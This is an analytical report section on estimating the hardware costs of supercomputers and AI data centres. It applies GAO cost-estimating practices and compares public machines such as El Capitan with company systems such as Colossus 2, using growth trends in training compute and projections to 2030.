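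An outdated price can cause a large error, since Epoch AI's 2023 study found that GPU prices had typically fluctuated by a factor of about 1.5 since 2019. The formula may also use a price from after the purchase, because buyers can agree on a price years before a machine starts operating. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that the same overhead applies to every machine, particularly those built five years ago.

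As with Tianhe-2, leaving out an upgrade distorts the unit price more than the total. The analyst should add the upgrade's cost or use the original speed.

Inflation has a smaller effect, but careful analysts can easily disagree about how to adjust for it. Pilz and colleagues convert costs to 2025 dollars with a US producer price index for data processing and hosting services. GAO recommends the index whose mix of goods best matches the purchase, and gives a consumer price index as an example of a poor choice for a fighter aircraft. The hosting services index is not a close match for a supercomputer, but it is probably closer than a consumer price index.

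Epoch AI's table lists Frontier's $600 million cost as $620 million in 2025 dollars. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would give about $650 million starting from 2022, when the machine opened, or $745 million starting from 2019, when Oak Ridge signed the contract. The starting year matters more here than the choice of index, but an estimate should state both.

### Which of GAO's standards an outsider can meet

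GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* sets out 12 steps and 18 best practices for agencies that estimate the cost of their own programmes and for the auditors who check them. A good estimate should be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible.

An outsider can fully meet the main documentation standard, which is that an analyst unfamiliar with the programme can repeat the calculation and get the same result. That requires recording the source and date of each figure, what it covers, the price index used and the reason for each assumption. Outsiders can also check their arithmetic and adjust for inflation.

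The analyst can also run sensitivity tests by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating the cost. Each range needs a reason, because adding and subtracting an arbitrary percentage does not count as a sensitivity test, according to GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate and their Best Practices*. The next table tests the chip-count estimate of $336 million from the worked example. The 43% and 58% discounts follow from reports of what laboratories pay, and the other ranges are illustrative.

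| Assumption | Original value | Values tested | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per GPU | $20,000 | $16,000 to $24,000 | 269 to 403 |
| Discount | 50% | 58% to 43% | 282 to 383 |
| Support per year | 5% | 3% to 8% | 309 to 377 |
| Engineering share | 10% | 5% to 15% | 319 to 356 |

The list price and the discount affect the estimate most. For three of the four assumptions, the highest value puts the estimated cost above the $360 million ceiling, so the ceiling narrows the range more than better engineering information would.

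GAO also recommends cross-checking major costs with a second method. Outsiders can do this for the total, as in the worked example, but seldom for the network or storage alone. The second method must use different evidence, because two chip-count estimates based on the same list price will agree even if the price is wrong. Epoch AI's estimates of data centre power from cooling equipment are between 77% and 118% of reference values, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had adjusted the cooling model partly to fit those values.

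GAO defines an independent cost estimate as one made by a group outside the buying organisation, so an outside analyst's estimate easily qualifies. Reconciliation is harder, because the two teams must compare their assumptions and explain the difference between their estimates, which normally requires access to the buyer's own estimate. Outsiders also cannot divide the cost into detailed components, replace estimates with actual payments as the work proceeds, or obtain the management approval that GAO requires before it considers an estimate valid. Publishing the calculation for others to criticise is the nearest substitute for that approval.

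Agencies have not always had to meet these standards. According to GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization’s Estimating Guidance*, the Department of Energy's 2010 order on project management required only one of the 12 steps, an independent estimate at CD-2 and CD-3 for projects of $100 million or more. In February 2018, the head of the Department's acquisition office wrote that El Capitan did not have to follow the order, though officials agreed that the purchase should follow the order's best practices.

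## What the costs show about the growth of AI training compute

Cost estimates that are too rough for a single machine can still show how quickly spending rose if they are all off by the same factor, because that factor cancels out of the growth rate. Pilz and colleagues built their dataset partly to measure such trends. They collected data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones, using company announcements, TOP500 entries, records of AI models and automated web searches. They included systems that had AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the fastest system at the time.

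The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of the H100 chips that Meta said it owned, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Most of the growth rates are based on the 57 systems in the dataset that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they began operating. Each rate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the measure, so it is an average growth factor that depends on all the systems, not just the first and last.

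| Growth per year | All leading systems | Company systems | Public systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | × 2.5 | × 2.7 | × 1.9 |
| Hardware cost | × 1.9 | × 2.1 | × 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Number of chips | × 1.6 | × 1.8 | × 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Performance per chip | × 1.6 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 to 1.8 |

The ranges for public systems cover performance measured at 8-bit precision and at whichever precision is fastest. They are less certain than the other figures because there are fewer leading public systems. For example, the 90% interval for public hardware cost at 8 bits is 1.09 to 1.65, while the interval for all leading systems at 16 bits is 1.76 to 2.11.

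### Spending, performance per dollar and training time

The compute used to train a model depends on how fast the hardware is and how long it runs. The hardware's speed in turn depends on how much the developer spends and how much performance a dollar buys. Growth factors multiply in the same way:

Growth in training compute = spending × performance per dollar × training time

This leaves out utilization, the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. Pilz and colleagues assume that it stayed at 40%.

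For the leading systems as a group, performance grew 2.5 times a year and hardware cost 1.9 times, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3 times. Fitting a line to performance per dollar directly gives 1.36. The largest training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the growth in hardware cost, performance per dollar and run length gives about 3.5 times a year, which is too low. Sevilla and Roldan (2024) found that the compute used to train the largest models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, and the figure usually given is 4 to 5 times.

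Most of the gap comes from comparing the wrong systems at the wrong precision. Companies carried out the vast majority of training runs, so the comparison should exclude the slower growth of public machines. Developers also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and then partly to 8-bit, which gave them more computation for the same money. A comparison at 16 bits leaves out that gain.

| Growth per year | All leading systems, 16-bit | Company systems, fastest precision |
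|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | × 1.9 | × 2.05 |
| Performance per dollar | × 1.3 | × 1.47 |
| Training time | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Training compute | × 3.5 | × 4.2 |

The second column matches the observed 4.2 exactly, but this is partly luck, since the 90% interval for the observed figure is 3.6 to 4.9. Measured in doublings, half of the growth in that column came from higher spending, a little over a quarter from better performance per dollar and a little under a quarter from longer training. Epoch AI attributes a larger share to longer training, about a third since 2018.

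Pilz and colleagues also estimated the hardware performance that the training runs required. It grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the performance of the largest company systems grew by a factor of 3.0, a difference that is not statistically significant. Throughout the period, the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known run needed. The size of the largest machine therefore did not directly limit training, and forecasters should not assume that a company devotes its entire largest machine to one model.

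Cottier and colleagues found faster growth in hardware cost, 2.5 times a year, because they priced the hardware behind each leading model instead of the largest machines in existence. They also calculated an amortized cost, which counts only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus energy. They estimated this at $40 million for GPT-4, a twentieth of their estimate for buying the hardware. Amortized cost grew 2.4 times a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference between this rate and their own figure of 1.9 partly to the rising cost of research staff, but the 2.4 figure excludes staff, and longer training runs are a better explanation.

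### Public machines compared with company machines

The largest machine at Livermore cost $171 million when it was Sierra and $600 million when it was El Capitan, using GAO's figure and NNSA's budget. About six years separate them:

(600 ÷ 171)^(1/6) = 1.23

Spending therefore grew by a factor of roughly 1.2 a year, or slightly less after inflation. El Capitan's 64-bit peak is about 22 times Sierra's, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.36 a year, the same rate as for leading AI systems at 16 bits. Two machines are weak evidence, and the exact match is a coincidence, but the comparison suggests that the government was not getting noticeably less technical progress for its money. It fell behind because its budgets grew more slowly. Over six years, annual growth by a factor of 1.23 multiplies a budget by 3.5, while the companies' factor of 2.06 multiplies it by 76.

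Public supercomputers became faster mainly because each chip did. Summit had 27,648 GPUs in 2018, and El Capitan has more than 44,000 packages that each combine a CPU and a GPU, an increase of only about 8% a year. Companies also bought better chips, but they bought many more of them as well.

As a result, companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest. The true shift was probably larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. These shares are based on who owns the machines, but public researchers can also use company machines by renting them through cloud services.

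The TOP500 is a poor guide to this shift. Participation is voluntary, and companies have to interrupt paid work to run LINPACK, its benchmark. The benchmark also uses 64-bit numbers, which AI training does not need. Microsoft's Eagle scores only about 27% higher than Fugaku on LINPACK, but it is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits because Fugaku has no GPUs. Benhari and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of the list's top machine grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023. Applying that rate to AI hardware would have badly underestimated its growth.

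In early 2025 El Capitan ranked first on the TOP500, but its 16-bit performance was about 44 exaFLOP/s, only 22% of the 198 exaFLOP/s of xAI's Colossus.

### How cost errors could distort the trend

The growth rate of costs may be too high, because the early and later costs come from different sources. The costs used for Summit and Sierra, which led at the start, are published prices that reflect laboratory discounts. Most of the later leaders belong to companies, and their costs come from the chip-count formula with a discount of only 15%. The early costs may therefore be too low compared with the later ones.

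As an illustration, suppose that the costs at the start were half of what they should have been, and that this error shrank steadily to nothing over six years. Growth of 1.9 times a year multiplies costs by 47 in that time. The true increase would be half as large, a factor of 23.5:

23.5^(1/6) = 1.69

True growth would then be about 1.7 times a year. If the error had instead disappeared abruptly halfway through, when companies overtook governments, it would distort the fitted line more, and true growth would be about 1.6. (This assumes that the systems are spread evenly over the period.)

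An error of this size is possible, since Summit's published cost of $220 million is little more than a third of the formula's $600 million. Pilz and colleagues list Summit as the leading system in June 2019 and Colossus, at $7 billion, as the leader in March 2025. Between those dates, the price of the leading system grew by a factor of 1.8 a year if we use Summit's published cost, but only 1.5 if we use the formula for both systems.

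The results for companies alone answer this objection well. Most published costs are for public machines, so the companies' costs are largely estimates throughout, and they grew faster than the costs of the whole group. A switch from public to company prices cannot explain their growth. Changing discounts could have had an effect, but probably a small one. If the largest buyers' discount had widened from 15% to 33% over six years, the companies' growth rate would fall only from 2.06 to 1.98.

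The choice of starting year may matter as much. Several systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the trend line, but Pilz and colleagues left them out of the regression because their data for those years was too thin to tell whether these were really the largest systems until 2021 or the dataset had missed others. Including these systems would probably have lowered the growth rates. Spending on the leading systems seems to have grown by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 a year, with the upper half of that range more likely for companies.

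### The largest machines in late 2026

Updating the comparison requires Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centres, which covers far more of the market. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. But it is little use for tracking public machines. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site generally needs about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete to be included, and even Aurora was expected to draw no more than 60 megawatts.

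The database measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same peak performance at 8-bit precision. In late November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 1,019,000. SpaceXAI owns both Colossus 2 and the original Colossus.

The next table shows its growth. The power, capacity and total cost figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), except in the November row, which uses the later ranking and Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that and construction for the rest, so the hardware cost is the power in gigawatts times $26 billion.

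| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Total cost ($ billion) | Hardware cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 35.8 | 24.6 |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 47.3 | 32.4 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | 58.0 | 39.8 |

Only the last column is comparable with the $7 billion for the first Colossus. The two figures come from different methods, but the methods give similar costs for that system. Pilz and colleagues put it at 300 megawatts including cooling, and dividing by their overhead of 1.10 leaves 273 megawatts of IT power. At $26 billion per gigawatt, its hardware would cost $7.1 billion.

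On these figures, the hardware cost of the largest system grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between March 2025 and November 2026, faster than the earlier trend. The estimate for Colossus 2 may be too high, because its first 110,000 GPUs work out at about $56,500 each, compared with $43,600 based on the price of a GB200 rack. Reducing the November 2026 figure in proportion gives $25 billion and growth by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

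The owner's accounts provide a further check, much as a budget line does for a government computing centre. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the company's capital expenditure was $20.7 billion in 2025 and $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which $7.7 billion was for AI. Excluding the first quarter of 2025, these figures add up to $26.7 billion for the year to March 2026. Epoch AI's figure of $18.6 billion for Colossus 2 in early April is below this total, which also covers rockets and satellites. The total is not a strict upper bound, because it may exclude leased equipment.

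Short-term growth rates are unreliable because the estimates change often. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the estimated cost of the Abilene site rising from $15.9 billion to $31.2 billion between 28 October and 1 November 2026. About half of the increase was a correction to the earlier estimate, and the rest was new capacity.

Growth estimates from longer records are steadier. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Colossus 2 was close to that trend line in November. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest data centre doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI assumes a fixed cost per watt, so cost grows at the same rate, and performance per dollar must grow about 1.4 times a year to account for the rest of the growth in capacity.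 If training time also still grows 1.4 times a year, training compute grows 4.6 times a year. This agrees with the estimate of 5 times a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which has a range of 4 to 6.

El Capitan has the equivalent of about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, and it cost less than 2% as much as Colossus 2's hardware. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of known size was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about five days, while El Capitan would need five and a half months. No single run is likely to get all of Colossus 2, because SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, even if no network connects them.

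The public machines bought since then do not change this conclusion much. Discovery, at an estimated $500 million, and Alice Recoque, at €354.8 million, are in the same price range as El Capitan. Solstice is an exception because its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 17% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in November, but a company will probably own it.

### A $200 billion system in 2030

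Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus to June 2030. If hardware cost keeps growing by a factor of 1.9 a year, the leading system will then cost about $200 billion, have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. They expect the building to add about $90 billion. The next table compares their projected hardware costs with those of the largest sites by power that Epoch AI tracks, again estimated at $26 billion per gigawatt.

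| Date | Projection ($ billion) | Largest site built or planned | Its hardware cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 14 | Colossus 2 | 25 |
| June 2027 | 25 | Colossus 2 | 40 |
| June 2028 | 50 | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 59 |
| June 2029 | 100 | None of this size | |
| June 2030 | 200 | None of this size | |

In June 2026 the largest system was a year ahead of the projection, but that lead will shrink on current plans. Hardware cost grows by a factor of only about 1.5 a year from Colossus 2 in 2026 to Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028. Reaching $200 billion by 2030 would then require growth by a factor of more than 1.8 a year, and a site more than three times as large as any that Epoch AI expects by 2028.

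The lack of a suitable site is only weak evidence against the projection. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only once construction has started, and companies can go from empty land to a working site in under two years. A system for 2030 might therefore not appear in the database until 2028. Larger plans exist but are less certain. The older dataset includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, and a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus that Epoch AI marked as unlikely.

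Quartz (2026) reported about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment for Stargate, but these totals cover a programme with many sites rather than a single system. The largest site, in New Mexico, would have 1.75 gigawatts and about $46 billion of hardware.

Money could also become a constraint. Quartz put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $413 billion in 2025 and expected $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Spending would therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, less than the 1.9 in the projection. The cost of the largest machine can grow faster than total spending by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI expected the big cloud companies' spending to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on savings.

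The projection is also very sensitive to the growth rate. Starting from $7 billion in March 2025, growth of 1.7 times a year, the rate in the illustration above, leads to about $114 billion in June 2030, while the companies' rate of 2.06 leads to about $310 billion. A modest error in the early prices therefore matters more for the 2030 projection than for any comparison of past machines.

A single system costing $200 billion in 2030 is possible, but current plans support the trend only as far as 2028. Companies could well spend that much on training hardware but split it across several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly split the hardware for some earlier models. The cost of the largest machine would then be a less reliable guide to the size of the largest training run.

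Growth in training compute could slow even if spending stays on trend. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better hardware and methods. It expects runs to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, hardware spending would have to grow about 2.9 times a year, instead of 2.05, to keep training compute growing 4.2 times a year. The leading AI companies could manage this for a time by taking over capacity that others now use. But Epoch AI notes that once they use most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend on total production, when the industry is already spending almost $1 trillion a year.

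### What public costs can still calibrate

Public machines are now too small to show how much the largest AI system costs, but analysts can still use their prices to test methods of estimating what company systems cost. El Capitan cost about $14 per teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the estimate for Colossus is $35. A laboratory discount of 50% instead of 15% explains a factor of 1.7 of the difference, leaving a factor of about 1.5. AMD may charge less than NVIDIA for the same peak performance, or the estimate for Colossus may be too high.

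Frontier provides a check on Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, which underlies the recent estimates. Its hardware cost roughly $432 million, using the illustrative rates for engineering and support, and The Next Platform put its power at 29 megawatts, which gives about $15 billion per gigawatt. Replacing the laboratory's 50% discount with 15% raises this to $25 billion, or about $21 billion with the higher peak power that Pilz and colleagues list, 40 megawatts including cooling. With the 15% discount, then, the cost per watt of this 2022 machine with AMD chips is within about 20% of the one Epoch AI applies to company data centres in 2026, whichever power figure is used.

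Solstice would be a better test than either machine because it will use the same generation of NVIDIA chips as Colossus 2. It will help only if the Department of Energy publishes the full price of the hardware as well as its own contribution.
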